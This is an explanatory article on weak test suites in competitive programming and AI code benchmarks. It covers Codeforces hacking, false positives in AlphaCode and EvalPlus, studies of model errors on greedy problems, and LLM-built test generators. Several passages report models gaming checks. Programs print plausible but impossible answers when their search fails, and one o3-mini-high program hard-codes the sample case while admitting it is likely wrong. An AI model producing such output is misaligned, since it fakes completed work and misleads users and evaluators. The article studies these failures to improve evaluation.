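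Other scores resulted from weak tests. In *Hermes*, also from 2004, a postman must walk along a grid to see a list of points in order. A greedy program that always took the shorter of two possible next steps scored only 10 points. Forišek then ran it once for every step, each time reversing the choice at that step alone, and this "almost greedy" program scored 45. Half of the tests had lists of at most 20 points, too few to make a complicated input, although the problem statement had led contestants to expect up to 80.

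Forišek also explained why no known procedure can judge programs both efficiently and with certainty. Any correct program can be altered so that it starts by reading the first n bits of its input as values for the n true-or-false variables of a logical formula, and prints a wrong answer if those values make the formula true. The altered program is correct only if no values make the formula true. A fast and infallible judge could therefore solve the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

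He considered asking for formal proofs, but thought them far beyond school students and usually much more complicated than the algorithms themselves. He was more interested in a practice from the TopCoder contests, where contestants read one another's programs and tried to break them. But he wrote that even this put the burden of proof on the wrong people, because programmers should show that their own code is right.

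### Hacking

Codeforces has a similar practice, called hacking. Under rules set out by the site's creator, MikeMirzayanov, the judge runs each program on only a few tests, called pretests, during the contest. A contestant who passes them can lock the problem, giving up the right to resubmit. They can then read the solutions of others in the same "room", a random group of about 40, and propose an input to break one of them.

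The site checks that the input is valid and runs the program on it. A successful hack earns 100 points and takes away the victim's points for the problem, while a failed one loses the hacker 50 points. An attempt therefore gains points on average if it has a better than one in three chance of success. After the contest, the judge runs the remaining programs on the main tests.

Hackers have an advantage over setters because they have read the program they are trying to break. In some contests, mostly easier ones, anyone can hack. According to qwexd's guide for users, these contests are followed by a 12-hour hacking phase with no points at stake, after which the judge reruns every submission with the new tests added.

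MikeMirzayanov later announced "uphacking", which gives highly rated users a week after most contests to hack any solution. Codeforces adds successful tests to the problem's permanent set, but a program accepted during the contest keeps its verdict. Some programs are therefore listed as accepted even though they fail the current tests, which matters to anyone who uses these verdicts to train or evaluate a model.

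Um_nik, a problem setter, wrote in 2024 that hacks during contests seemed to happen mostly when the problem's authors had missed one popular wrong solution, though Um_nik gave no count. By then, Um_nik's coordinator wanted the pretests to be the same as the final tests, which leaves less for hackers to find. namespace_std later complained that Codeforces had disabled both hacking and uphacking for most of the easier problems in its second division, so weak tests there were not improved.

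### "Proof by AC"

Contestants shorten "accepted" to AC, and they jokingly call treating acceptance as proof "proof by AC". In *Greedy algoritms*, a thread on the USACO Guide forum, someone asks what to do about an accepted greedy solution that they cannot prove. One reply is "If it's accepted, that means it's good enough". The thread also includes a complaint that it is uncomfortable to write a working algorithm without knowing why it works. In *Can you hack me?*, myee (2022) invited attacks on a greedy program for Codeforces problem 1641D. The program had passed all the tests, but myee could not prove it correct and had only estimated one of its thresholds.

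In *wrong solution passes*, Axial-Tilted (2024) described submitting a quick program for problem 1132E that passed all 90 tests but was wrong. The input gives the size of a bag and the number of items of each weight from 1 to 8, and the task is to find the heaviest load that fits. Axial-Tilted discovered the error in July 2024 while trying to prove the program correct, and found a counterexample with a bag of size 889, 120 items of weight 7 and 105 of weight 8. All 105 of the heavier items and seven of the lighter ones fill the bag exactly, but the program answered 888.

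One commenter was "waiting for the proof by AC meme". Another, who usually moved on as soon as a program was accepted, asked where the counterexample had come from. Axial-Tilted replied that it came from thinking about what the program did and realizing that the program made no sense. Within three hours of the first post, the counterexample was among the problem's tests and the verdict had changed to "wrong answer". Axial-Tilted did not describe the program's method, so it is unclear whether it was greedy.

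*Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) cites a 2023 study, *Who Judges the Judge*, of 541,552 accepted programs for 939 problems from the contest site AtCoder. The study used randomly generated extra tests and found wrong programs among those accepted for 43.1% of the problems. The share of accepted programs that were wrong may be much smaller.

### AlphaCode and its false positives

Early benchmarks for code-writing models also treated a program as correct if it passed every test, but their tests were often weaker than the contests' tests. One reason is that Codeforces cuts off tests longer than about 400 characters, so anyone who copies tests from the site misses the long ones.

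Li, Choi and colleagues ran into this problem while building DeepMind's contest-solving system, described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for each contest problem and ran them on the sample tests, which removed about 99% of them but often left thousands. A second model then generated more inputs, and the system grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted at most ten programs, one from each group, starting with the largest group.

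Li and colleagues suggested that this worked because programs can be wrong in many different ways, while correct ones tend to agree. Programs that share a popular but wrong greedy rule are an exception, because they also agree with one another and can form a large group.

With a million attempts per problem, AlphaCode's largest model wrote at least one program that passed the samples on 92% of the validation problems, but the system solved only 34% of them. The limit of ten submissions explains part of the gap, since a correct program could pass the samples and never be submitted. On other problems, every program that passed the samples was wrong.

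"Greedy" was the most common tag on these problems. With 10,000 attempts and ten submissions, the largest model solved 25.0% of the problems with that tag, compared with 8.8% of those tagged as dynamic programming. The tags describe approaches that work, so these figures don't show how often the model used a greedy rule where none was correct. To get more varied programs, the researchers put randomly chosen tags in the prompts, so some prompts would have labelled a problem "greedy" even when no greedy rule could solve it.

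Li and colleagues also measured how often tests accepted wrong programs. They compared their dataset, CodeContests, with two earlier benchmarks, APPS (10,000 programming problems) and HumanEval (164 short Python tasks). For each dataset, they took 50 problems that a smaller model had apparently solved and checked one passing program per problem by hand.

| Dataset | Average tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong |
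| --- | --- | --- |
| APPS | 21 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% |
| CodeContests, before extra tests | 12 | 62% |
| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 4% |

The researchers made the extra tests by altering existing inputs, for example by changing a number slightly or swapping characters. They also dropped validation and test problems that still had too few tests, so the fall from 62% to 4% reflects both the extra tests and the dropped problems.

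The 4% comes from two wrong programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. The 4% also leaves out programs that gave correct answers but were too slow for the problem's limits. With those included, 46% of the passing programs should have been rejected.

Li and colleagues' check on the new tests could also hide a common mistake. They ran 30 supposedly correct programs on each altered input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. If one of those programs used a wrong rule that the original judge had missed, any input that exposed it would be discarded. If all 30 shared the mistake, the wrong output would become the official answer. Researchers later rebuilt these tests in CodeContests+.

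### EvalPlus

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, added tests to HumanEval, as had been done for CodeContests. Their tool, EvalPlus, raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. For each task, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution and asked for difficult inputs, which produced about 30. The tool then made about a thousand more through changes such as altering numbers and repeating or removing list items. For 83 of the 164 tasks, the researchers also wrote conditions that inputs had to meet, so that programs would not fail on input the task did not allow. A program passed if its outputs matched those of the reference solution.

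On the larger set of tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, as 20 of its 145 previously accepted solutions failed. ChatGPT's score fell from 73.2% to 63.4%, as 16 of its 120 failed. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, beat it on the larger set with 64.6% and 67.1%.

These results concern weak tests in general more than greedy rules. In one example, ChatGPT had to return the sorted elements common to two lists. Its program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which does not keep the order. The original tests happened not to expose this error.

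Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the reference solutions, or 11%: ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One solution, meant to recognize valid dates, was missing a pair of brackets and so rejected the 31st of every month, including 31 December 1999. The original tests did not include a date that revealed this error.

Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores on small subsets chosen in several ways. Tests chosen to run every branch of the reference solution, averaging 11.3 per task, gave GPT-4 86.0%, not far below its original score. Tests chosen to reject wrong programs written by other models, averaging 13.8 per task, lowered its score to 78.7%, close to the 76.2% from the full set. This suggests that different models make some of the same mistakes.

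### A dataset of hacks

Codeforces users had been writing tests, called hacks, against particular wrong programs for years. Hort and Moonen collected them in a dataset, Codehacks, which draws on about a million hacking attempts from 1,647 contests. Roughly 40% of the attempts succeeded, about three quarters of those by forcing a wrong answer and most of the rest by making a program run too long. Codeforces supplied only part of the input when it was long, so Hort and Moonen had to drop 104,765 of the 393,382 successful hacks, leaving 288,617 for 5,578 problems.

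The dataset includes few of the programs that these hacks broke. Codeforces's rules for automated visitors prohibited collecting source code, so Hort and Moonen looked for the hacked programs in Code4Bench, a 2018 dataset of 3.4 million Codeforces submissions. They found 2,196, fewer than one per hundred hacks. For the other hacks, their dataset includes the input that broke a program but doesn't record the program's mistake.

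"Greedy" is the third most common tag on the hacked problems, after "implementation" and "math". The tag is common across Codeforces and describes the problem, not the hacked program, so its rank doesn't show that greedy programs are especially easy to hack. The collection also depends on how good each problem's original tests were. Hort and Moonen note that some of the hacks may be easy ones that succeeded only because the judge had few tests, while problems with thorough tests may not appear.

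## Model failures traced to wrong ideas, 2025 to 2026

A successful hack proves that a program is wrong, but someone has to read the program to learn whether the fault is in the algorithm or the code. In 2025, two groups of researchers did this for programs written by language models, and both found that wrong algorithms were a leading cause of failure. The evidence that unsound greedy rules in particular caused failures is weaker, and some of it has other explanations.

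### Ratings by type of problem

*LiveCodeBench Pro*, a benchmark published in June 2025, has 584 problems from Codeforces, the International Olympiad in Informatics and university contests. Its team, which included olympiad medalists, collected most problems during the contests, before solutions could appear online. They labelled each problem by type rather than trust the Codeforces tags, because anyone with an accepted solution can edit those tags and some users mislabel problems on purpose. They labelled 163 problems (28%) as greedy, though a problem can have several labels.

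The benchmark rates models on the scale that Codeforces uses for people. A contestant whose rating equals a problem's difficulty rating has an even chance of solving it. More generally, a contestant with rating r solves a problem of difficulty d with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)).

The researchers gave each model the rating that best fitted its successes and failures, both overall and for each type of problem. Pass rates alone would be misleading because some types are much harder than others. The greedy problems average 1708 in difficulty, compared with 2431 for the dynamic programming problems.

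Most of the models compared were rated below 1500 on greedy problems. They did much better on problems that call for standard data structures or a step-by-step derivation. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, was rated 2116 overall, but on dynamic programming it performed above the level of grandmaster, a title for very strong contestants. The comparison grouped greedy problems with game theory and other types that depend on a single observation, after which the program is usually short.

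The greedy label, like the tags in the AlphaCode results, marks problems that a greedy rule can solve, so a low rating on them doesn't show that a model overuses greedy rules. A model that often used greedy rules where they don't work would lose points on dynamic programming problems, which were among the types o4-mini-high handled best.

One of the easiest greedy problems, with a difficulty of 800, is about Monocarp, who takes chests of coins from fullest to emptiest until he has at least k coins. The task is to add as few coins as possible to the chests so that he stops with exactly k. The correct rule is to add up the chests in the same order, stop before the first one that would take the total above k, and add the missing coins to the fullest chest.

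Suppose the chests hold 5, 4 and 1 coins and k is 6. After the 5, taking the 4 would make 9, so the correct rule is to stop and add one coin to the first chest. A program that skipped the 4 and took the 1 would reach 6 without adding anything, but Monocarp would not skip a chest. An exchange argument proves the correct rule. Making Monocarp take a smaller chest instead of a larger one would require filling the smaller one at least to the larger one's level, and filling the larger one to the same height would take fewer coins.

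A program by o3-mini, another OpenAI model, failed on this problem, although the formula gives a contestant with o3-mini's overall rating of 1777 a 99.6% chance of solving it. The team chose the problem as an illustration, so this failure is weak evidence of how often o3-mini missed easy greedy rules.

### Reading 250 rejected programs

The medalists also read 125 rejected programs by o3-mini and 125 by people with similar ratings, and labelled the errors in each. The model's programs had 34 more errors in algorithm logic than the people's and 25 fewer in implementation logic. Only the people's programs had mistakes in initializing variables or formatting input and output.

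These counts show the mix of failures, not how often each kind happens. With 125 failures on each side, a model that makes fewer coding slips than people with the same rating will have more failures due to wrong ideas, even if its ideas are just as good. The medalists read failures in this detail only for o3-mini, although their preliminary checks suggested that other models of the time failed in similar ways.

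The most surprising difference was that o3-mini had 45 more programs that failed the sample tests. At least 45 of its 125 rejected programs (36%) therefore gave wrong output on examples printed in the problem statement, so they don't fit the usual description of a greedy program that passes the samples and fails on edge cases.

The main reason is probably that o3-mini could not run code in this evaluation, while people can test their programs on the samples before submitting. A model with a terminal would have detected many of these failures and could have fixed them, so its remaining wrong programs would mostly be ones that passed the samples. The share of a model's wrong programs that pass the samples therefore depends partly on its tools, and that share can rise even as the model's programs improve.

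### Ten attempts and longer reasoning

The rating of o4-mini at its medium setting rose from 1793 with one attempt per problem to 2334 with ten attempts, any of which could succeed. Greedy problems were among the five types with the largest gains, along with game theory and problems that require many separate cases. *LiveCodeBench Pro* suggests that a solver can often hypothesize the answer to such problems, so additional educated guesses help.

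Suppose a problem has four plausible greedy rules, one of which is right, and a model picks one at random each time. It succeeds 25% of the time with one attempt and 94% with ten. The model never has to recognize the right rule, because the hidden tests reject the wrong ones. Problems that need a long derivation and a long program rarely have so few candidate answers.

However, large gains from repeated attempts don't prove that a model is guessing. A model that produces a valid argument one time in four and a flawed one the other three would have the same success rates, 25% and 94%.

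The benchmark's team also tested the effect of reasoning, in which a model writes out long working before it answers. They compared DeepSeek's V3 with R1, its reasoning counterpart, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode. R1's rating was nearly 1,400 points higher than V3's in combinatorics and about 700 higher on problems about one advanced data structure. Ratings on greedy problems rose little in either comparison, and Claude's rating in game theory fell with thinking mode on. The researchers left open whether this was a limit of the method or whether stronger reasoning would eventually bring large gains, a question that two pairs of models from early 2025 could not settle.

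### A taxonomy of one model's errors

*Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested R1 on 80 problems from nine university contests held in China in 2024, leaving out the hardest ones. R1 solved only five. Of the other 75 programs, 63 gave wrong answers, seven did not compile and five ran too slowly.

Two members of a university programming team read the failed programs and labelled every error they found. If a program seemed to have several errors, they corrected it until a judge accepted it, then put the suspected errors back one at a time to see which ones caused a failure. The two agreed closely on the 15 programs they used to check their labelling scheme.

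Choosing the wrong algorithm accounted for 12.4% of the errors. Wei and colleagues give the common example of a greedy algorithm used where the problem needs dynamic programming or exhaustive search. Such an algorithm may pass simple tests and fail on edge cases. Another 5.0% of the errors fell into a separate category for greedy algorithms, which covers rules that make poor local choices and rules that nobody has proved or validated for all inputs.

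The percentages for each type of error fit a total of 161 errors, which would mean 20 wrong algorithms and eight errors in the greedy category. Not all of the 20 were greedy, so by these labels there were between eight and 28 greedy mistakes. Another 17 errors came from misreading the problem, and 14 from mishandling edge cases or input boundaries.

Labeling a failure as an unproved greedy rule is partly a judgment about its cause. Accepted greedy programs also lack proofs, so a missing proof can't by itself explain a failure. The cause can also be hard to identify. One program keeps a list of possible improvements and chooses from it k times, each time taking the one with the largest immediate gain, which is a greedy rule. But one of the errors marked on it is about boundaries, because the program did not use an approximation tied to the limits np ≤ 20 and k ≥ 200, where n, p and k are inputs.

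Wei and colleagues then diagnosed each failure and told R1 how to repair it. If several rounds of this did not work, they wrote a new prompt that gave the idea of the algorithm and details of how to implement it. R1 ended with 46 accepted programs out of 80. Of the 41 new ones, 33 replaced programs that had given wrong answers, so R1 could often write a correct program once it had help with the diagnosis or the idea. Six others replaced programs that had failed to compile, so that part of the gain had nothing to do with ideas.

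### Inputs chosen to defeat greedy rules

Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, tested for greedy behaviour more directly, by choosing inputs on which particular greedy rules fail. For most of the tests, the models answered in text instead of writing a program. There were three problems, each with its own greedy rule:

- In graph colouring, the task is to colour the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that linked points differ. The rule starts with the points that have the most links and gives each one the first colour that is allowed.
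- In the knapsack problem, the rule takes the items worth most per unit of weight first, skipping any that no longer fit.
- In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The rule always goes to the nearest city not yet visited.

One test set contains random inputs, and a "hard" set contains only inputs for which the greedy rule does not find the best answer. The table gives the percentage of inputs solved optimally. GPT-4o was prompted to think step by step, which R1 does by default.

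| Problem | Greedy rule, random | GPT-4o, random | GPT-4o, hard | R1, random | R1, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph colouring | 98.0 | 60.7 | 25.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Knapsack | 75.3 | 48.0 | 18.0 | 62.7 | 48.7 |
| Travelling salesman | 30.7 | 31.3 | 24.7 | 34.7 | 32.0 |

The hard inputs were designed so that the greedy rule scores zero. GPT-4o's scores also fell sharply on two of the three problems, which Duchnowski and colleagues took as further evidence that models without special training in reasoning mainly follow a greedy strategy. R1's scores fell much less.

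Following the listed rules exactly would have solved 75.3% of the random knapsack inputs and none of the hard ones, so GPT-4o was clearly not doing that. Part of the drop in graph colouring is due to size. The greedy rule solves nearly all networks of four or five points, so the hard set contains only larger ones. Inputs on which a greedy rule fails may also be harder for any method.

Another test in the study counts against that last explanation, at least for the knapsack problem. In an "inverted" version, the solver must choose the items with the lowest total value that together weigh at least a given amount. The researchers set this amount so that the right answer is exactly the items left out of the best knapsack, but the wording suggests a different greedy rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50.7% on random inputs to 36.7% on hard ones, a loss of 14 points compared with 30 on the original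 version. R1 lost less than five points, compared with 14. These smaller losses would be expected if the models were following greedy rules suited to the wording, because the researchers had chosen the hard inputs to defeat the rule for the original version.

The results don't identify one greedy rule that GPT-4o was using. With the thief's three ingots, for example, taking the ingot with the highest value per pound first fails, but taking the most valuable ingot first gives the best load. Inputs like this are common in the hard set, where taking the most valuable item first solves 61.3% of the knapsacks, far more than GPT-4o solved.

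Limits on answer length also matter. GPT-4o had at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each text answer, which left little room to compare alternatives. The researchers read 100 of R1's failures from these text tests and from tests of a reworded version of each problem. In 93 of them, R1 reached its token limit before settling on an answer, so these failures were not greedy solutions.

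When GPT-4o instead wrote a program that passed the problem to an exact solver, which searches for a provably best answer, the difference between random and hard inputs disappeared. It solved 89.3% of the random knapsacks and 92.0% of the hard ones.

### Programs that stop searching early

In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared exact solvers with algorithms language models wrote themselves. They gave three newer models 100 problems, including schedules, packing tasks and number puzzles. In one condition, the model had to write the whole algorithm in plain Python. In another, it only described the variables and constraints, and Google's OR-Tools solver did the search.

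The programs in plain Python returned more wrong answers than those that used the solver. For GPT-5.3-Codex, 18.8% of the answers returned were wrong in plain Python, compared with 10.7% with the solver. The figures were 39.1% and 16.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 14.4% and 12.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the model misreads the problem, the solver will correctly solve the wrong problem. But it won't return an answer that breaks the constraints it was given.

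Wang and colleagues estimated how many errors came from the search by counting the problems that a model got wrong in plain Python but right with the solver. By this estimate, faulty search caused about 63% of GPT-5.3-Codex's wrong answers in Python, 51% of DeepSeek's and 29% of Gemini's.

Some of these programs returned valid but suboptimal answers. More often, they ran a greedy or other search up to a fixed number of steps and, if it found nothing, printed an answer in the right format that could not be correct. For a puzzle about fitting squares into a larger square without overlap, GPT-5.3-Codex's program put every square in the same corner when there were more than 34. DeepSeek-V3.2's program for a puzzle about a knight's route on a chessboard, which contained the comment "hope for the best", listed the cells row by row after its searches failed.

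Unlike a plausible greedy rule that is usually right, the row-by-row list in these programs doesn't come from any rule for choosing well. It passed the development checks because they tested only whether the program finished in time and produced output in the right format, without comparing its answers with correct ones. Many of the 100 problems also have no known method that is always fast, so a plain Python program may have to stop before it has tried everything. Contest problems, by contrast, have an efficient solution that their setters already know.

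In a further condition, Wang and colleagues asked the models for speed as well as correctness. They told the models writing plain Python to use heuristics (shortcuts without a guarantee) whenever possible and to avoid exhaustive search as the main approach. They call the result a "heuristic trap", because a model may replace a complete search with an incomplete one. On a number-square puzzle, GPT-5.3-Codex's first program tried every arrangement in the smallest case. The version written for speed dropped this exhaustive search and relied on random swaps, mostly among cells in rows that looked wrong. Accuracy fell from 82.6% to 8.7%.

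That was the largest drop on any problem among the plain Python programs, but the average effect was small. Among the problems where GPT-5.3-Codex gave up completeness in this way, its accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 percentage points, while DeepSeek's fell by 3.7. An incomplete search can find more answers than a complete one that runs out of time, but it doesn't guarantee that they are the best.

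### Guessing and other explanations

A rejected program doesn't show whether the model guessed, in the sense of choosing a rule without checking that it works. *LiveCodeBench Pro* notes, however, that models often justified their solutions with confident but incorrect arguments.

In a few cases, the model came closer to guessing openly. In one contest problem, which is not a greedy one, the program must work out a hidden bracketed expression by querying the judge. A solution by o3-mini-high handled only expressions with three terms, the size in the sample, and printed a fixed pattern for everything else. The model wrote that this was "almost certainly wrong on many hidden expressions".

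A model may also fail because it recalls a well-known method from its training data when a problem resembles a familiar one. Wang and colleagues found this in a task about buying goods in several cities at the lowest total cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both wrote programs that visited every city, as in the travelling salesman problem, although the task allowed the buyer to skip some. In an audit of 750 wrong answers from programs that used the solver, such recall was the main cause of 16%. The models more often overlooked a constraint or misunderstood the required output.

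Familiarity also affected the text answers. GPT-4o solved 60.7% of the random graph-colouring inputs, but only 1.3% when the problem said that points *without* a link must have different colours. Few of its errors seemed to come from answering the familiar question by mistake, since Duchnowski and colleagues found that, across the three inverted problems with a worked example in the prompt, only about 10% of its wrong answers would have been right for the original version.

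The wording around a task can also influence which algorithm a model chooses. Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler ran 46,535 experiments on 11 programming tasks that each have several valid solutions (*The Invisible Lottery*, 2026). Changing irrelevant details, such as a team name or a colour theme, shifted the share of programs using a given type of algorithm by an average of 26 percentage points in five leading models, though half of the comparisons showed no shift. A single program is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually approaches a problem.

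Narula and colleagues studied choices among valid algorithms, so this result doesn't show that a team name can make a model choose an unsound greedy rule. Coin change was also one of the two tasks least affected by wording. The valid methods listed for it are dynamic programming and a type of exhaustive search, not "largest coin first". Models may avoid the wrong rule on textbook problems like this one because the standard solution often appears with the counterexample in training data.

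A lack of tools may account for other failures. OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with a terminal and several attempts, while the benchmark's team measured 2334 with ten attempts and no terminal. The team conjectured that tools explain most of this 385-point difference. With a terminal, a model can run the samples, stress test its program on small inputs, and look for patterns in the correct answers. This would catch many wrong greedy rules, but not those that fail only on larger inputs.

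A more direct way to test the guessing explanation is to change one step and observe the result. A June 2026 study did this by having models write a proof before the program. In the REFUTE benchmark, models must find an input that breaks a given wrong program.

### Contest results in 2026

The ratings from June 2025 are now well out of date. The best rating then was 2116. By mid-2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the tracking site Codesota's table for *LiveCodeBench Pro* with a rating of 2887. Under the rating formula, this increase raises the chance of solving a problem with a difficulty of 2500 from 10% to 90%.

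The comparison is rough because the benchmark keeps adding problems, and ratings can depend on the contests used. In 2025, o4-mini-high's rating was above 2300 in some contests and around 1900 in the latest ones. The team suggested that setters might have begun choosing problems that are hard for models, to discourage cheating. On the older and easier LiveCodeBench, scores are now so high that the testing company Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. Its *LiveCodeBench* page lists Claude Fable 5.1 first, with 90.52% on 1 September 2026.

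A system built on the model Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC has also outscored every human contestant on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that the system scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human score was 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. The system worked under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants.

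The system repeatedly generates different solutions, evaluates them and refines them, so a wrong first idea does much less harm. Ginsburg measured the effect of this loop on the previous year's problems with a smaller model, which scored 291 points after training and 468 with the loop added. The threshold for a gold medal that year was 438.3.

In 2025, every model tested scored 0% on problems with a difficulty above 3000, but this has probably changed. A model rated 2887 would have about a one in three chance of solving a problem rated 3000. Models that can run their own code should also fail far fewer sample tests.

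It's less clear whether greedy problems are still a relative weakness. Codesota's table gives one overall rating for each model, and the olympiad score combines all types of problem, so a model could improve greatly on both and still be worse at greedy problems than at others.

A high contest rating also doesn't guarantee reliable programs outside contests. Wang and colleagues tested three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose plain Python programs gave wrong answers about one time in seven.

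## Test suites rebuilt to reject wrong programs, 2025 to 2026

Error rates like these depend on the tests used to identify wrong programs. Until 2025, researchers mostly improved test suites by adding more tests, as with AlphaCode's CodeContests and EvalPlus. Several groups then began to measure how well a test suite separates correct programs from incorrect ones, and used language models to build better suites.

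### A test suite as a classifier

*AetherCode* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of olympiad and university contest problems, treats all the tests for one problem, its test suite, as a single classifier that sorts programs into correct and incorrect. Two rates describe its accuracy:

true positive rate = correct programs accepted / all correct programs

true negative rate = incorrect programs rejected / all incorrect programs

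If a suite accepts 38 of 40 correct programs and rejects 54 of 60 incorrect ones, its true positive rate is 95% and its true negative rate is 90%. Neither rate means much alone. For example, a suite that rejected every program would have a perfect true negative rate.

Some researchers instead report precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. Here it is 38 out of 44, or 86%. As with programs filtered by sample tests, precision falls when fewer of the candidates are correct, even if the suite stays the same.

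A test suite can have a high true negative rate and still accept every program that uses a particular wrong greedy rule. Suppose 30 of 1,000 wrong programs for the lecture-hall problem use "fewest conflicts first", and the other 970 crash or use rules that fail on three intervals. A suite whose inputs all have eight intervals or fewer could reject all 970, but it would accept all 30, because "fewest conflicts first" never fails on inputs that small. Its true negative rate would be 97%. Adding another 1,000 crashing programs to the pool would raise the rate to 98.5% without any change to the suite.

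### Validators

In the new systems, a language model writes the validator that contest setters used to write by hand.

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the tests for 11,690 of the CodeContests problems. Its validators accepted only 67.1% of the 1.18 million tests generated by AlphaCode's team as legal. An illegal test can make a sound greedy program look wrong. For example, "earliest start first" is correct for the lecture hall problem if the problem statement promises that no request contains another. Changing one number in a legal input could create the requests 1–9, 2–3 and 3–4, and the program would fail on an input it never had to handle.

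Wang and colleagues compared the old and new suites on 10,166 problems. For over 4,000 of these, the old suite rejected at least 90% of the incorrect programs but accepted at most 10% of the correct ones. The two main causes were illegal tests and the old dataset's failure to accept alternative correct answers.

A model can also make mistakes when it writes the validator. Wang and colleagues ran each validator on the sample inputs and sent it back to the model if it rejected any of them. This check catches a validator that is too strict, but not one that misses a constraint. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) addressed that gap by having the model write 10 legal inputs and 30 that narrowly break a rule. The model then wrote three validators, and the system kept the one that classified the most inputs correctly. For *AetherCode*, people checked every validator by hand.

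### Generators

A language model can't directly write out a test input as large as a network of a million points, but it can write a short program, called a generator, that does. For CodeContests+, the model first listed likely mistakes and special cases, then wrote a generator and about 20 commands that set the size and shape of the input. If an input failed validation, the model received the reason and revised the generator. Running each command with one to five random seeds gave an average of 25 to 98 tests per problem.

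AutoCode uses three kinds of input, which differ in how well they expose a wrong greedy rule. The first is every possible input up to some small size. With whole-number times from 0 to 6, there are 21 possible lecture-hall requests and 1,771 ways to choose three of them if requests can repeat. These include counterexamples to both "earliest start first" and "shortest first". For example, "shortest first" fails on the requests 0–3, 2–4 and 3–6. Many contest problems allow thousands of small cases in a single test, so one test could include all 1,771. This method works without guessing which rule a programmer will use, but its inputs are too small to include the counterexamples to "fewest conflicts first" that have nine or eleven intervals.

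The second kind consists of random and extreme inputs. Large random inputs catch a greedy rule that fails often, such as "largest coin first" with coins of 1, 10 and 25. Extreme values catch overflow and other coding errors. Zhou and colleagues also include in this group inputs designed to break common greedy algorithms, which can expose a rule that fails only on rare inputs if the model writes a test for that rule.

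The third kind is structured to make certain programs run as long as possible. It mainly catches slow programs and would expose a wrong greedy rule only by accident.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a slow program from its own dataset, HardTests. The input is a row of up to 100,000 squares with different heights, and the task is to find the longest walk to the right that never goes uphill. A correct greedy program reads the row once, restarting its count at every rise. A language model wrote a program that gave correct answers but simulated a separate walk from every square. It was fast enough on random heights, where each walk soon ended, but it ran out of time on a row of steadily falling heights, which required about five billion steps.

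In HardTests, a language model writes some small inputs directly and writes generators for the rest. If a problem has a yes-or-no answer, the model writes a separate generator for each answer, because random inputs might all have the answer "no" and a program that always printed "no" would pass. For the last group of inputs, the model describes several flawed programs, works out where each would fail, and writes generators for those cases.

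These tests are better partly because they reject slow programs. In the HardTests evaluation, 30.0% of the incorrect programs written by language models failed because they exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the incorrect human programs.

Zhou and colleagues removed one kind of input at a time to measure how much each contributed. The full system accepted 1.3% of incorrect programs. This rose to 1.7% without the exhaustive small inputs, 1.6% without the random and extreme ones, and 1.4% without the slow cases. These differences are small, given margins of error of about 0.2 points. The study did not test the inputs aimed at greedy rules separately from the other random and extreme ones.

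### Reference solutions and checkers

Each input also needs a correct output, which usually comes from a reference solution that a contest judge has accepted. For HardTests, He and colleagues ran up to eight human programs per problem, looked for two that agreed on more than 90% of the inputs, and used the outputs they agreed on as the expected ones. If one of the two used a greedy rule that failed on 5% of the inputs, the pair would still qualify but would disagree on the inputs that expose the rule. If both used the rule, the expected outputs for those inputs would be wrong.

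Some problems have several right answers. If the lecture-hall requests are 1–3, 2–4 and 5–6, a program can grant the last one along with either of the others. A judge that compared the output with a single stored answer would reject one of these solutions. A checker should instead confirm that the chosen requests appear in the input, don't overlap, and are equal in number to those in the reference solution. Comparing the number of requests is essential for catching greedy errors, since even a bad greedy rule produces a list without overlaps.

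Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of Codeforces problems have several right answers, and 25.4% of the problems in HardTests needed a special checker. AutoCode chooses checkers the same way it chooses validators, by running three candidate checkers on 40 outputs with known verdicts.

### How accurate the new suites are

HardTests, published in May 2025, covers 26,600 problems. The model that wrote its tests cost about $0.23 per problem. The paper compares HardTests with CodeContests and with TACO, an older dataset with test inputs written directly by a language model. On programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, average precision was 79.2% with HardTests, 61.0% with TACO and 51.6% with CodeContests. On the hardest problems, precision was 17.8% with TACO and 55.9% with HardTests, so 44% of the programs that passed HardTests were still wrong.

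The advantage was smaller on programs by stronger programmers. On GPT-4o's programs, HardTests had a precision of 93.2%, compared with TACO's 87.8%. On human programs, its precision was slightly lower than TACO's, at 79.1% compared with 81.5%, but it accepted 93.0% of the correct programs, while TACO accepted 80.8%.

CodeContests+ followed in June 2025. Wang and colleagues evaluated it on 1.72 million human submissions, with up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect programs per problem. They counted the problems for which both the true positive and true negative rates reached a given threshold. With an average of 25 tests per problem, the new suites reached the threshold on over 80% more problems than the old ones did with 101. With 98 tests, they reached it on almost twice as many problems as the old ones.

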